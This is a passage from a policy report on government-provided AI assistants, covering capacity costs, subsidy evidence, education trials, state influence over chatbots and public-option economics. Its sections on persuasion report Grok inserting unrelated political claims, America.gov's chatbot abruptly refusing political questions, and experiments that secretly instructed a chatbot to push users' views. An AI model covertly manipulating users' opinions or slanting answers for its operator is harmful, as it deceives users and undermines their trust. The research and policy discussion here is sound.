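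These are light users, each getting 40 seconds of output a day at the 50 tokens a second Nam assumes. Nam warns that larger models, longer conversations and agents would reduce the number of people the processors can serve. The table below shows the effect of changing these assumptions one at a time and then together. The new values are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Assumption | Tokens per processor per second | Tokens per user per day | Daily users with 256 processors |
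|---|---|---|---|
| Nam's estimate | 10,000 | 2,000 | 18.4 million |
| Answers three times as long | 10,000 | 6,000 | 6.1 million |
| A larger model that runs at a quarter of the speed | 2,500 | 2,000 | 4.6 million |
| One agent task a day, which takes 20,000 extra tokens | 10,000 | 22,000 | 1.7 million |
| All three changes | 2,500 | 26,000 | About 350,000 |

Each of these changes is plausible. SK Telecom's A.X K1 has about 500 billion parameters, seven times as many as Llama 3.3, although speed doesn't always fall in proportion to size, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. An agent that fills in a benefits application may have to read several long documents and check its work, and Nam's estimate leaves out the computing power needed for reading.

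The government eventually offered 512 processors across the three consortia, which doubles every figure in the last column. That would be enough for about 37 million people asking short questions, or about 700,000 with all three changes. South Korea can probably afford a free chatbot for everyone who wants one, but it would need many more processors to give everyone an agent, a goal it plans to work towards from 2027.

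This also weakens the argument about prices. An additional user costs very little while some processors are idle, but once all of them are busy, each new user either slows the service for others or requires more hardware. A service without usage limits also attracts the users who cost the most to serve. Nam points out that people who currently pay for AI could move their heaviest work to the free Korean service, and the public would then pay for it.

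### Who doesn't use AI

A universal offer would still be worth considering if many people wanted AI and couldn't afford it. In the United States, the clearest gap is between age groups. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 61% of adults under 30 used ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over. Among all adults, 44% did, up from 18% in 2023, although Pew changed its question wording in 2026.

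People with more education also reported more AI use at home in a 2025 Census Bureau survey, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?*. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company, cites a 2025 Brookings Institution analysis in which 57% of all adults and 67% of those with a bachelor's degree had used generative AI for personal purposes.

The effect of income on AI use is less clear. An Epoch AI and Ipsos survey from March and April 2026 found that Claude's users were much wealthier than those of other assistants. Yet 44% of high earners used no AI at all, The Decoder reports. These people could easily afford $20 a month or use a free version, so price can't be what stops them. They may not trust AI or see a use for it. Some poorer people presumably feel the same way, and a free subscription wouldn't change their minds.

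*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a hospital experiment in which researchers offered randomly chosen patients a free chatbot to use before their consultations. Patients used it before 998 of 5,828 visits, or 17.1%. Younger patients, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors were more likely to use it. Although everyone chosen received the same offer, older and unemployed people benefited least from the free access.

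### Subsidised computers and internet access

Governments have spent heavily on giving people access to earlier technologies, and economists have measured the results unusually well. They found that subsidies were effective at increasing access but much less effective at improving education.

Romania gave low-income families vouchers worth €200 towards a home computer. In 2008, 52,212 eligible households applied, but the government could afford only 35,484 vouchers. It ranked applicants by monthly income per family member and gave vouchers to those below about $27. Families just below this cutoff received a voucher but were otherwise almost identical to families just above it. *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital* (Malamud and Pop-Eleches, 2010) compared the two groups using a method called regression discontinuity.

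The vouchers raised families' likelihood of owning a computer by more than 50 percentage points, and their children used one for three to four more hours a week. The children also scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on a test of computer skills, but their grades in maths, English and Romanian fell by about the same amount. A drop of that size would move an average pupil in a group of 100 from the middle to roughly 37th from the bottom.

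Grades seem to have fallen because children mostly played games. The education ministry had offered 530 free digital lessons, but few parents reported having educational software on the computer. Grades fell less in families with rules about homework. Malamud and Pop-Eleches treat this as only suggestive, because parents who set such rules may differ in other ways.

Peru ran a larger programme in schools, giving children in rural primary schools laptops from One Laptop per Child, a project that designed cheap computers for poor countries. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2017) studied 318 schools, which were randomly assigned to receive laptops or not. After 15 months, the schools in the programme had 1.18 computers per student, up from 0.12. Children used computers much more at school and at home, but the study found no effect on maths or language scores.

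*The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026) followed 531 schools until 2019 to test whether teachers had simply needed longer to learn how to use the laptops. It ruled out an average gain in academic performance of more than 0.05 standard deviations, which is tiny. Children became better at using the project's own laptops but no better at using the internet. Schools in the programme were supposed to send teachers to a 40-hour training session. Their teachers were 35 percentage points more likely to have had training, but they did not have significantly better digital skills.

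From 1998, the United States' E-Rate programme paid between 20% and 90% of what schools spent on internet access and communications, but it did not pay for computers. In *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools*, Goolsbee and Guryan (2006) studied California's public schools between 1996 and 2000. They found that by 2000 there were about 68% more connected classrooms per teacher than there would have been without the subsidy, but they found no significant effect on test scores.

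AI could turn out differently, because an assistant can explain a maths problem, which a laptop alone can't do. But it can also do the homework, which threatens learning more directly than a computer game does. Romania's subsidy also gave families a computer that most of them would otherwise have lacked, whereas a free AI subscription often replaces a free assistant that the person already has.

### Trials of AI access

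Several recent experiments have randomly assigned people access to AI, and the results are more encouraging. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 to solve a business problem with or without an AI assistant. The assistant narrowed the gap between people with more and less formal education, which suggests that those with less education have more to gain from access. But the gap remained when participants did a follow-up exercise without AI.

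Students can learn from an assistant, though. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial with 211 undergraduates over two sessions about a week apart. Students with access to AI learned more, mostly by asking it to explain concepts, and kept a smaller gain after they lost access. The trial covered only university students in supervised sessions, and about 30% of those with access chose not to use the AI.

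The largest gains have come from programmes that organised how students used AI. In Nigeria, secondary students practised English with Microsoft's Copilot for six weeks. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* reports that their results improved by about 0.3 standard deviations, which it equates to nearly two years of typical learning. Students who attended more sessions improved more, although they may also have been keener. The programme also gave students extra lessons, so AI may not account for the whole improvement. Google DeepMind (2026) ran a trial of Gemini's Guided Learning feature with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone, and the country's education minister called the result "strong evidence that carefully designed AI can help improve learning outcomes".

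These trials are a small part of a mostly weak literature. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers reviewed more than 800 papers on AI in schools and found 20 with strong evidence that a tool caused a change in learning. None of those 20 studies took place in American schools.

### What Estonia has found so far

Estonia's AI Leap is the best test of a national programme, because the University of Tartu is running a large randomised trial of it with Stanford and OpenAI. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, students use a version of ChatGPT that asks questions before it helps. If a student requests an essay on Greek gods, it first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. The designers check its behaviour against 19 criteria from Estonian educational psychologists. The pilot year, including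 training and research, cost €4 million, or about €160 for each eligible student and teacher.

Students got access in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 of about 20,000 had activated an account, and just under half of those used it each week, which is fewer than one in five eligible students. Most students in the country already used AI, and many presumably still prefer an assistant that simply answers the question. The programme's organisers say they aren't trying to maximise use, which is sensible, but a tool that teaches better can help only the students who use it.

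Teachers' use of AI has changed more. In a survey from late 2024, almost half had never used AI for work. In spring 2026, 95% of nearly 800 teachers surveyed in the AI Leap teacher programme had used it for work. Teachers got premium accounts, training and regular meetings with colleagues at the same time, so it is hard to know which helped most, or how many teachers would have started using AI anyway.

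Access also depended on the school. *Tehisaru* (Õpetajate Leht, 2026) describes visits to five upper secondary schools and 33 interviews with students and teachers. It reports that the biggest surprise was the gap between schools, some of which didn't know how to create an account. Apolitical expected the first results on learning by the end of 2026. Estonia has already extended the programme across general and vocational education for the current school year, according to Eurydice, the European education information network.

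### Universal, targeted or tied to training

Buying everyone a paid subscription is the hardest option to justify. Most of the money would go to people who already use AI or don't want to, and no trial has shown that upgrading a whole population from free to paid versions produces benefits worth the price. South Korea's service is also hard to justify as a way of widening access, because it competes with free assistants that millions of Koreans already use. It has to be justified mainly by its other aims, such as depending less on foreign companies.

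Targeting makes more sense, but income alone is a poor guide to who needs help. Romania could target by income because poor families couldn't buy computers. With AI, a government would do better to look for people who don't use it and could benefit, such as older people who struggle with official forms or adults with little formal education. It could also give paid subscriptions to people with a specific need, such as jobseekers or small businesses, for long enough to find out whether the subscriptions are worth buying.

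The evidence is strongest for combining access with good teaching. Peru's training did not make teachers more skilled, and Malta's two-hour course mostly determines who gets a subscription. Nigeria's students practised with an assistant in regular sessions, which is more like taking a class than receiving a free subscription. For many people, a government could run such classes with free or inexpensive models and spend the savings on teachers.

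Governments could also spend much less than they do now to find out whether the subscriptions do any good. When a programme has more applicants than places, as Romania's did, the government can choose applicants by lottery and compare the winners with the losers a year later. Malaysia has just added 100,000 places to its scheme. If more people apply than that, it could run such a lottery at almost no cost.

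## Does public provision make AI more democratic, or give the state too much influence?

A government might fund an assistant even if the economic return is small, because access to AI affects how much power citizens have. Supporters want ordinary people to have good tools and voters to have some control over how AI behaves. Critics don't want a government to run a service that people consult about politics, their health and their legal problems. The evidence so far suggests that a government would struggle to use an assistant to secretly change many people's political views. It could much more easily have the assistant refuse awkward questions or record who asked them, and existing programmes have published few protections against either.

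### Equal tools for citizens

People often need help most when they face an organisation that knows more than they do, such as a benefits office, an employer or the other side in a court case. If the organisation uses AI and the individual doesn't, the gap widens. Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* compares a public assistant to roads and the postal service, which everyone can use. Malta's economy minister, Silvio Schembri, gave a similar reason for the country's deal with OpenAI: "we refuse to let our citizens stay behind in the digital age".

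Officials already use AI on individual cases. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity-sector staff about AI in UK local government. One described a social worker who asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and got a summary with a completely different meaning. If the social worker hadn't checked it, the person being assessed might not have received the right care. A family with its own assistant could compare the assessment with the care plan and find such a mistake itself.

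Free assistants can already compare two documents, so the family wouldn't need a paid subscription. But having an assistant helps little if the council can ignore the family's complaint. Mushkani (2026) argues in *The urban right to AI*, a thesis on city planning, that residents should also have a right to know when a city uses AI and a way to challenge the result.

### Control by voters

Since shortly after ChatGPT's release, security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for "public AI", which public institutions would develop under democratic control and for public benefit. In *How to build AI for democracy*, they accept that public bodies can become corrupt, but argue that voters can at least replace the people in charge. They write that "democracies give us more say in how they operate than corporations do".

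Companies can easily change what their chatbots tell people. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including some about baseball (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). Grok's users could complain or stop using it, but they had no vote on what it said.

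Buying subscriptions gives voters little control, since OpenAI still decides how ChatGPT behaves in Malta. The argument for democratic control supports a public model, or a commissioned service with terms the government can enforce. Even then, elections are an imprecise way to govern an assistant, because people choose a government mostly for other reasons. The winning party also controls a service that people may ask about its opponents. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues from the left that public ownership "is no guarantee of democracy" if elites still control the technology.

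### Independence from foreign companies

Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir point out in *Policy 101* that a handful of private companies develop most frontier models, although they build on decades of publicly funded research. For most countries, these companies are also foreign, so citizens have little influence over them or over the governments that regulate them. South Korea's President Lee made a similar argument when he called for Koreans to manage their own data.

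Public bodies can lose influence even over products they pay for. One person Lyu and colleagues interviewed said that councils were "at the mercy of vendors" when they wanted changes. Microsoft has won over £1 billion of public contracts in this market since 2018, nearly three times as much as Palantir, the next largest supplier.

A domestic programme may still depend on foreign models. Singapore trained the first versions of SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, from scratch. Recent versions mostly adapt open-weight models from Google and Alibaba, according to *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). This is safer than depending on a subscription, because the developer can't switch off a model that Singapore has already downloaded. Malta's scheme, by contrast, encourages people to rely on American companies.

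### The case against a government assistant

Some of the UK interviewees suggested a nationally owned "sovereign AI" as an alternative to the big suppliers, but feared it could have political biases or help the authorities monitor people. One said that a country could build a better model of its own, "but then you get into political distrust". The same person was wary of the "big tech bros" who own the current tools. Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how common these fears are, but they show that people who distrust AI companies don't necessarily trust the state more.

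The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) argues that people who doubt the government's ability to regulate AI should worry even more about giving the government a larger role in it. Schneier and Sanders themselves concede that a state could build a model for the "oppression of its own citizens".

A government could learn a great deal from what people ask an assistant, since they might ask about an abortion, a tax debt or how to organise a strike. AsiaOne reports that South Korea's service will detect users' locations to suggest relevant services. Its agents will also need to know who users are to apply for benefits on their behalf. These features make the service more useful, but they also make it easier to link a person's questions to their official records. States have bought AI for surveillance before, including facial recognition for Chinese police forces.

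Public provision could also entrench a favoured supplier. Officials who have promoted one company's assistant to millions of people have a reason to play down its faults. The company may train the assistant to avoid answers that would embarrass ministers, even if no one asks it to.

### America.gov and the 2020 election

America.gov has already caused a dispute about political interference. Soon after its launch on September 29, the chatbot contradicted several of President Trump's claims, including his false claim to have won the 2020 election. A day later it stopped answering some political questions, according to New Vision's *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Lotz (2026) reported in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that some users got answers about the election and the January 6 attack on the Capitol while others got refusals.

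The change led to speculation that the administration had interfered, although the chatbot still contradicted some of Trump's other claims (The Straits Times, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, 2026). One innocent explanation is that a service for questions about passports and benefits doesn't need to discuss past elections. But the timing looks bad, and users can't tell a sensible limit from a political order unless they can see the chatbot's instructions. The US government also has "unbiased AI" rules for its suppliers, so it already takes an interest in how models answer political questions.

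### How well chatbots persuade people

Chatbots can be very persuasive when someone agrees to discuss politics with them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 issues.

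Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points relative to a control group. Telling them to use facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

A government wouldn't need a frontier model to do this. The researchers trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, which raised the effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

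In similar experiments, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump moved Americans' preferences by about two points on a 100-point scale, with stronger results in Canada and Poland, Scientific American reports. Opposition voters moved by 10 points or more in many cases, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). But Nature Asia notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Ordinary users also rarely argue about politics with a chatbot.

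Velez and colleagues tested something closer to secret manipulation. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

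The secret campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. If participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the secret campaign by about one point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

The secret campaign had little effect, partly because the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the topic. Those who did barely changed their minds. Users also rated the modified chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

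A government assistant would have more opportunities to persuade people, since they would often ask it about taxes and benefits. Yet participants whose conversations offered more openings heard the argument over twice as often and were no more persuaded. A more serious limitation is that the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. A government that controlled a model's training could attempt more, over years instead of weeks. They also didn't test what happens when an assistant leaves out information, which is closer to what people suspected at America.gov.

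People may also discount an assistant if they distrust whoever provides it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss economic misconceptions with ChatGPT. It was less persuasive when participants had first read that its training data favoured the other party's sources. Opposition supporters might be similarly suspicious of a government assistant, which would limit propaganda but also make them less likely to believe correct answers about vaccines or voting rules.

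### State media in the training data

A state can influence an assistant it neither owns nor pays for, because models learn from the web and governments publish a lot of free text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public training dataset for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, overlapped substantially with these articles. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions.

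To test whether scripted articles change a model's answers, the researchers gave an open-weight model extra training on them. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer was which, judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government in 75% of pairs. There was no difference on questions unrelated to China.

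The researchers then compared 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the media were less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what their models trained on. However, the training experiment makes the explanation more convincing. The main results also held when the researchers repeated three of the six studies on newer models.

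Malta was one of the 37 countries. Waight and colleagues expect state influence to be strongest in languages that make up little of the training data and belong mostly to one country. Maltese fits that description, so official publications could affect ChatGPT's answers in Maltese even if the contract with OpenAI has no terms about them.

Governments that adapt a foreign open-weight model may inherit another state's views. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty, in which DeepSeek's chat model scored 5 out of 10 in Chinese and 1 out of 10 in English, while GPT-5.2 got full marks in both. A public developer could avoid some of this by choosing its own training data, though critics would worry about which data it chose.

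### Several suppliers

If people have several assistants to choose from, they can compare answers and notice when one refuses or takes a side. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes 7,500 scripted conversations in which assistants behaved very differently on contested topics, such as abortion and Catalan independence.

A choice of assistants protects citizens less well against biases that the models share. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from five countries in 16 languages and found that the language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the variation in political slant as the model did. Companies set different rules about what their assistants will discuss, but their models probably learn from much of the same text in each language.

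A government that buys from several suppliers can still have influence over all of them. South Korea has three operators, but one ministry oversees them all, and officials have suggested replacing any that attract too few users. If the ministry wanted the assistants to change a particular answer, all three operators would have a reason to comply.

### Keeping conversations away from ministries

In South Korea the companies store users' data, which is a partial safeguard against the government reading people's conversations. But the published terms don't specify whether ministries or the police can request the data. If the government introduces a "data dividend", it would also need to specify who receives the records that people share.

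Officials' assurances are less reliable than a legal ban, because a later government can withdraw them. *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool* (Smith, 2026) reports that Massachusetts officials say residents' data is safe with the state's AI assistant, but advocates have concerns. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* criticises the lack of transparency about how AI models store and process data, whether governments build or buy them. A clear rule would state how long the operator keeps conversations, who can see them and when a court can order their release.

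Leaving AI to private companies doesn't solve the privacy problem. Lyu and colleagues heard that council staff were secretly putting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT. The most private option is a model that people can run on their own hardware, but few people could run a large model that way.

### Published instructions

The operator of an assistant usually gives it a system prompt, a set of instructions that applies to every conversation and that users don't see. Velez and colleagues' secret campaign consisted of a change to this prompt. If a government published the prompt and every change to it, journalists could see whether someone had told the assistant to avoid a subject.

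Switzerland has gone further with Apertus, a model that public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025. Its developers published the charter they used to train it, which has eleven articles on principles such as human agency and personal autonomy. They asked Apertus about controversial issues, had another model score how well its answers followed the charter, and rewarded high scores. Sanders and Schneier report that in a survey of about 140 Swiss residents, average agreement with the principles was 97%. This is encouraging, though people agree more easily on a principle such as personal autonomy than on a particular answer about immigration.

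Published instructions can't show everything a model has learned in training. For instance, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which scored Apertus, may have passed on some of its own tendencies. Independent testers would therefore need to ask an assistant the same political questions regularly and look for changes. Velez and colleagues recommend such audits because secret persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's answers.

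### An arm's-length operator

Many democracies fund broadcasters without letting ministers edit the news. A public assistant could work similarly, with a legislature setting its purpose and budget and an independent board deciding how it answers. Waight and colleagues' study offers some indirect support. Models answering in the local language showed little or no extra favour towards the governments of countries with free media, including Nordic countries with large public broadcasters. Public funding for media doesn't seem to produce this favouritism unless the state also controls the content.

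Apertus is the closest existing example. Its scientists work for public institutions but don't want political input into the project. Sanders and Schneier note that this also isolates the project from the public oversight that a water or electricity utility would have. Making an assistant more independent of politicians gives voters less control over it. A legislature could balance independence and voter control by setting general rules in public and leaving individual answers to a board that ministers can't dismiss at will.

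### Which programmes have these protections

None of the main subscription and chatbot programmes has published all of these protections. Apertus has the most, although it is a model that others can build on, not a national assistant. People can use it free through a website run by a non-profit.

| Programme | Choice of supplier | Limits on ministries seeing conversations | Published instructions | Independence from ministers |
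|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | ChatGPT or Microsoft's product | Not known; the agreement is secret | None published for Malta | Companies run the products |
| South Korea | Three operators | Companies store the data; no published ban on government requests | None published | Companies operate the services, but a ministry oversees them |
| Malaysia | Several companies | Not known | None published | Companies run the products |
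| America.gov | One service, built with Google | Not known | Not known | No; it is a government service |
| Switzerland's Apertus | Anyone may download and host the model | Users can run it on their own hardware | Yes, the charter | Yes, public universities lead it |

Malta and Malaysia leave the assistants to companies, which makes it harder for ministers to slant the answers but also gives voters little control over the assistants. South Korea has the most to gain from stronger rules, because its agents will both answer general questions and provide access to public services. In its talks with the operators about safeguards, the government could require them to publish the instructions they give the agents and to refuse informal requests for users' conversations.

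## Could a publicly run assistant put pressure on private developers?

A public assistant could put pressure on private developers only if ChatGPT or Claude users would seriously consider switching to it. In other industries, cheap public competitors have changed private firms' prices by only one or two per cent, and not always downwards. Unusually, private AI companies also already give away a version of their product. A government can now offer a strong model without training one, by running an open-weight model that is a few months behind the best, but getting people to use it is probably harder.

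### The theory of the public option

The law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott set out the general case in their 2019 book *The Public Option*. *The Public Options Tool Kit* (Kahn, 2026) quotes their definition of a public option as an important service that the government provides at a reasonable cost and that "coexists, quite peaceably" with private ones. The US Postal Service, which competes with FedEx and UPS, is an example.

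A public option can put pressure on private firms by taking their customers. It can also do so by giving customers information, an idea known as yardstick competition. If a public company shows what a service costs to provide, a private one finds it harder to overcharge. Rosalind Dixon and Richard Holden, in a book review for Jotwell, trace the idea to a 1932 speech by Franklin Roosevelt in favour of public electricity. A public AI operator could publish its cost per user and its safety tests. It would then be harder for a private developer to claim that publishing such tests was impractical.

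Sitaraman and Alstott told Kuttner, co-editor of The American Prospect, that regulation and subsidies may be enough, without a public option, where a market works well and the product isn't essential to everyone. They saw little reason for a public version of Facebook, and warned that a state platform that limited speech would raise questions under the US First Amendment. A state assistant that refused some requests could raise similar questions.

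Dixon and Holden think the book says too little about how large the subsidy should be. A small subsidy may leave the public service too expensive for the people who need it, while a large one prevents private firms from competing on fair terms and makes taxpayers pay for people who could easily pay for themselves. A free assistant without usage limits has the problems of a large subsidy.

### How a public competitor can raise prices

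When a new competitor enters the market, a private firm may cut its price to keep customers who would otherwise leave. But if the customers who care most about price have already left, the firm may earn more by charging the rest a higher price.

A free public assistant can raise or lower the price of a private one, depending on how good the public one is. Suppose an AI company has 100 customers and can serve each of them at almost no cost. Seventy would pay up to $12 a month and thirty would pay up to $25. The company charges $12 and earns $1,200, since a price of $25 would bring in only $750. If the seventy switch to the public assistant, the company's best price becomes $25, and its remaining customers pay more than twice as much as before. But if the public assistant is so good that those thirty would pay at most $8 to use the private one instead, the company has to cut its price to $8.

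### Public pharmacies in Chile

In Chile, private pharmacies' prices rose after public pharmacies opened in their area. Local governments opened these non-profit pharmacies in 146 of 344 counties between 2015 and 2018. The three largest private chains had about 80% of the market and had been involved in a price-fixing scandal. *The Economics of the Public Option* (Atal, Cuesta and colleagues, 2024) tracked private pharmacies' prices and sales before and after a public one opened nearby. Openings were staggered, partly because of unexpected permit delays, so the researchers could compare places that had a public pharmacy with places that didn't yet.

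The public pharmacies charged about a third of the private price for the same drugs. Even so, private pharmacies had lost only 4% of their sales after 18 months, and they had raised their prices by 1%. The public pharmacies stocked fewer brands, had longer waits and were harder to reach. Each county had just one, and the average person had 20 private pharmacies closer to home. People who cared most about price switched anyway, which left the private pharmacies with customers who would pay more.

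Chileans still gained overall. Atal and colleagues estimate that a public pharmacy in every county would cut spending on drugs by 1.6%, or $61.5 million a year, slightly more than the pharmacies would cost. Ignoring the private price rise would lead to overestimating the saving by 64%.

A public assistant could divide the market in much the same way, with casual users switching and programmers staying with Claude. But AI companies already serve most casual users for free, so it would mainly take users who see advertisements, not people who pay $20 a month. It would also lack the pharmacies' cost advantage. Most of the pharmacies bought drugs through a public agency that also negotiated for hospitals, whereas few governments buy as many AI processors as Google does.

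### Subsidised milk in Mexico

In Mexico, competition from a state milk company lowered private milk prices. The company, Liconsa, sells milk at about a third of the average price of private brands. In *Should the Government Sell You Goods?*, Jiménez-Hernández and Seira (2022) used household purchase records to study the effects of more than 1,500 new Liconsa shops. A year after a shop opened, nearby households were 10 percentage points more likely to buy state milk. The price of private milk fell by about 2.4%, and they found no sign that private sellers left the market.

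Mexico's state milk did worse than private milk in a blind tasting, and customers often had to queue for it early in the morning. But it made up 13% of urban milk sales by value, while Chile's public pharmacies had reached only about 4% of their market by the end of 2018. The larger share may explain why private sellers in Mexico cut their prices.

Jiménez-Hernández and Seira also modelled the effect of the government spending the same money on vouchers for private milk. Sellers would raise prices, capturing 26% of the subsidy. Prices would rise even more if the vouchers covered only some brands. Malta's free subscriptions are much like a voucher for two brands. Malta is too small to affect the list price of ChatGPT Plus, but a large country that did the same might push prices up.

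This is a good argument for a public assistant over free subscriptions, but it depends on private companies charging well above their costs. Mexico's government also covers 40% to 50% of the cost of producing and distributing its milk. A public assistant would need a comparable subsidy every year, and it would have to compete with free private assistants.

### City-owned broadband in the United States

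Public competition can also affect how much private firms invest. Some American cities have built fibre-optic networks that compete with private internet providers. A provider might upgrade its network to discourage a city from building one, or cancel an upgrade because a public competitor would take too many of its customers.

The economist Kyle Wilson has studied both effects for about a decade, and his results have changed. In an interview with Pomona College's *Q&A* from the time of President Biden's infrastructure plan, he said that only about one in five city networks replaced fibre that a private firm would have built within 20 years, and that the threat of public competition had prompted 1.7 private upgrades elsewhere for every city network. The published version, *Does Public Competition Crowd Out Private Investment?* (Wilson, 2025), concludes instead that city networks displace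 more private fibre than they encourage.

Wilson estimates that banning the public networks would cost consumers and cities $27 billion over ten years and raise private profits by $23 billion, so the networks were still worth having. Wilson (2016), an early draft, estimated a loss to consumers of only $1.11 billion over 20 years, for a ban in 30 states. All these figures come from simulations of how firms would behave, so they depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

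In *Dynamic Competition in Networked Markets*, Zou (2025) simulated a public broadband network in Boston and found that it would leave consumers worse off overall, with poorer households losing the most. Access to fibre would grow by 10%, but the main cable company would spend 10% less on upgrades and offer speeds 11% lower.

A frontier developer is unlikely to react as Boston's cable company did, because a cable network serves one area, while OpenAI can sell the same model all over the world. Losing some users in Switzerland would hardly change what it spends on training. A free public assistant would be a bigger threat to smaller domestic AI companies, because it could take a large share of their only market. This could reduce the competition OpenAI faces, even if the government meant to increase it.

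### Switzerland's Apertus

Switzerland's Apertus is the most developed public model, but it is much weaker than the frontier models. Version 1.5, released in July 2026 in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, can work with images, follows instructions better than the first version and has a reasoning mode. The Swiss AI Initiative, which runs the project, describes it as competitive with the best open models of the same size, but the best open-weight models are far larger.

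Liip, a Swiss software company, tested Apertus 1.5 on 20 questions put to a chatbot about the city of Zurich. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* reports that 75% of the model's answers were good, compared with 95% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in an OpenAI family released that July. The test was very small, and the difference comes to four answers, but the chatbot that the public uses runs on OpenAI's model.

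Apertus has cost little by industry standards. EPFL AI Center's *Apertus* gives the main contribution as more than 10 million processor hours on a public supercomputer, a total that includes research on other models. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that time would be worth about $20 million, excluding salaries. The subscriptions Malta has given out so far would cost as much in under three years at list price.

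*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since a single copy might serve thousands of people or never run. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider. This is a sensible use for a public model and doesn't require the model to be the best.

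Imanol Schlag, co-lead of Apertus, says in EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Its purpose is to give organisations a model they can inspect and build on. CSCS (2026), the national supercomputing centre, describes a longer-term goal of offering an open alternative to commercial models.

### Making a public model usable

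Most people can't use model weights unless someone runs the model and builds an app or website around it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that public institutions should do this work, because otherwise only organisations with enough money and engineers can use open models.

The non-profit Public AI Inference Utility provides a public assistant on a small scale. "Inference" means running a trained model to get answers. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), the larger version of Apertus 1.5 is available through a chat website and a service for software developers. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan want middle-sized countries to expand the utility together, which would spread the cost of the computers.

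Apertus gained a much larger potential audience in September, when the Swiss company Proton added it to Lumo, its privacy-focused assistant. Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*, reports that Apertus is now available to tens of millions of users, but does not say how many choose it. Users can agree to share feedback with the researchers, who have never had feedback from everyday use. Proton's director of AI, Eamonn Maguire, said that a European model "needs to be competitive so that people actually use it".

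### Larger proposals

Sitaraman now directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre that has applied the public option to AI. Its 2024 paper, *The National Security Case for Public AI*, proposes that the US government own and run computing, data and models, and regulate private AI companies like utilities. Its 2025 paper, *The Global Rise of Public AI*, compares nine governments and finds four approaches, of which the public option is one and others rely on companies to do much of the work.

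Drawing on experience of building AI infrastructure, Lockwood (2024) finds in *A critique of the call for public AI* that many proposals for public AI are out of date when they appear. Six months, a short time for a government, is "an eternity in the AI industry". A public laboratory that needed two years to get its budget approved and its computers installed could produce a model nobody wanted.

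Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* (2025) sets the more limited goal of having at least one fully open model that comes close to the best private ones. "Fully open" means that the developer publishes the training data and code as well as the weights, as Apertus's does. Apertus doesn't yet meet this goal.

### Running an open-weight model

Apertus can fairly be criticized as too weak to put pressure on private developers, but a government could run a public assistant on a stronger model that someone else has trained. On Epoch AI's combined measure of capability, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

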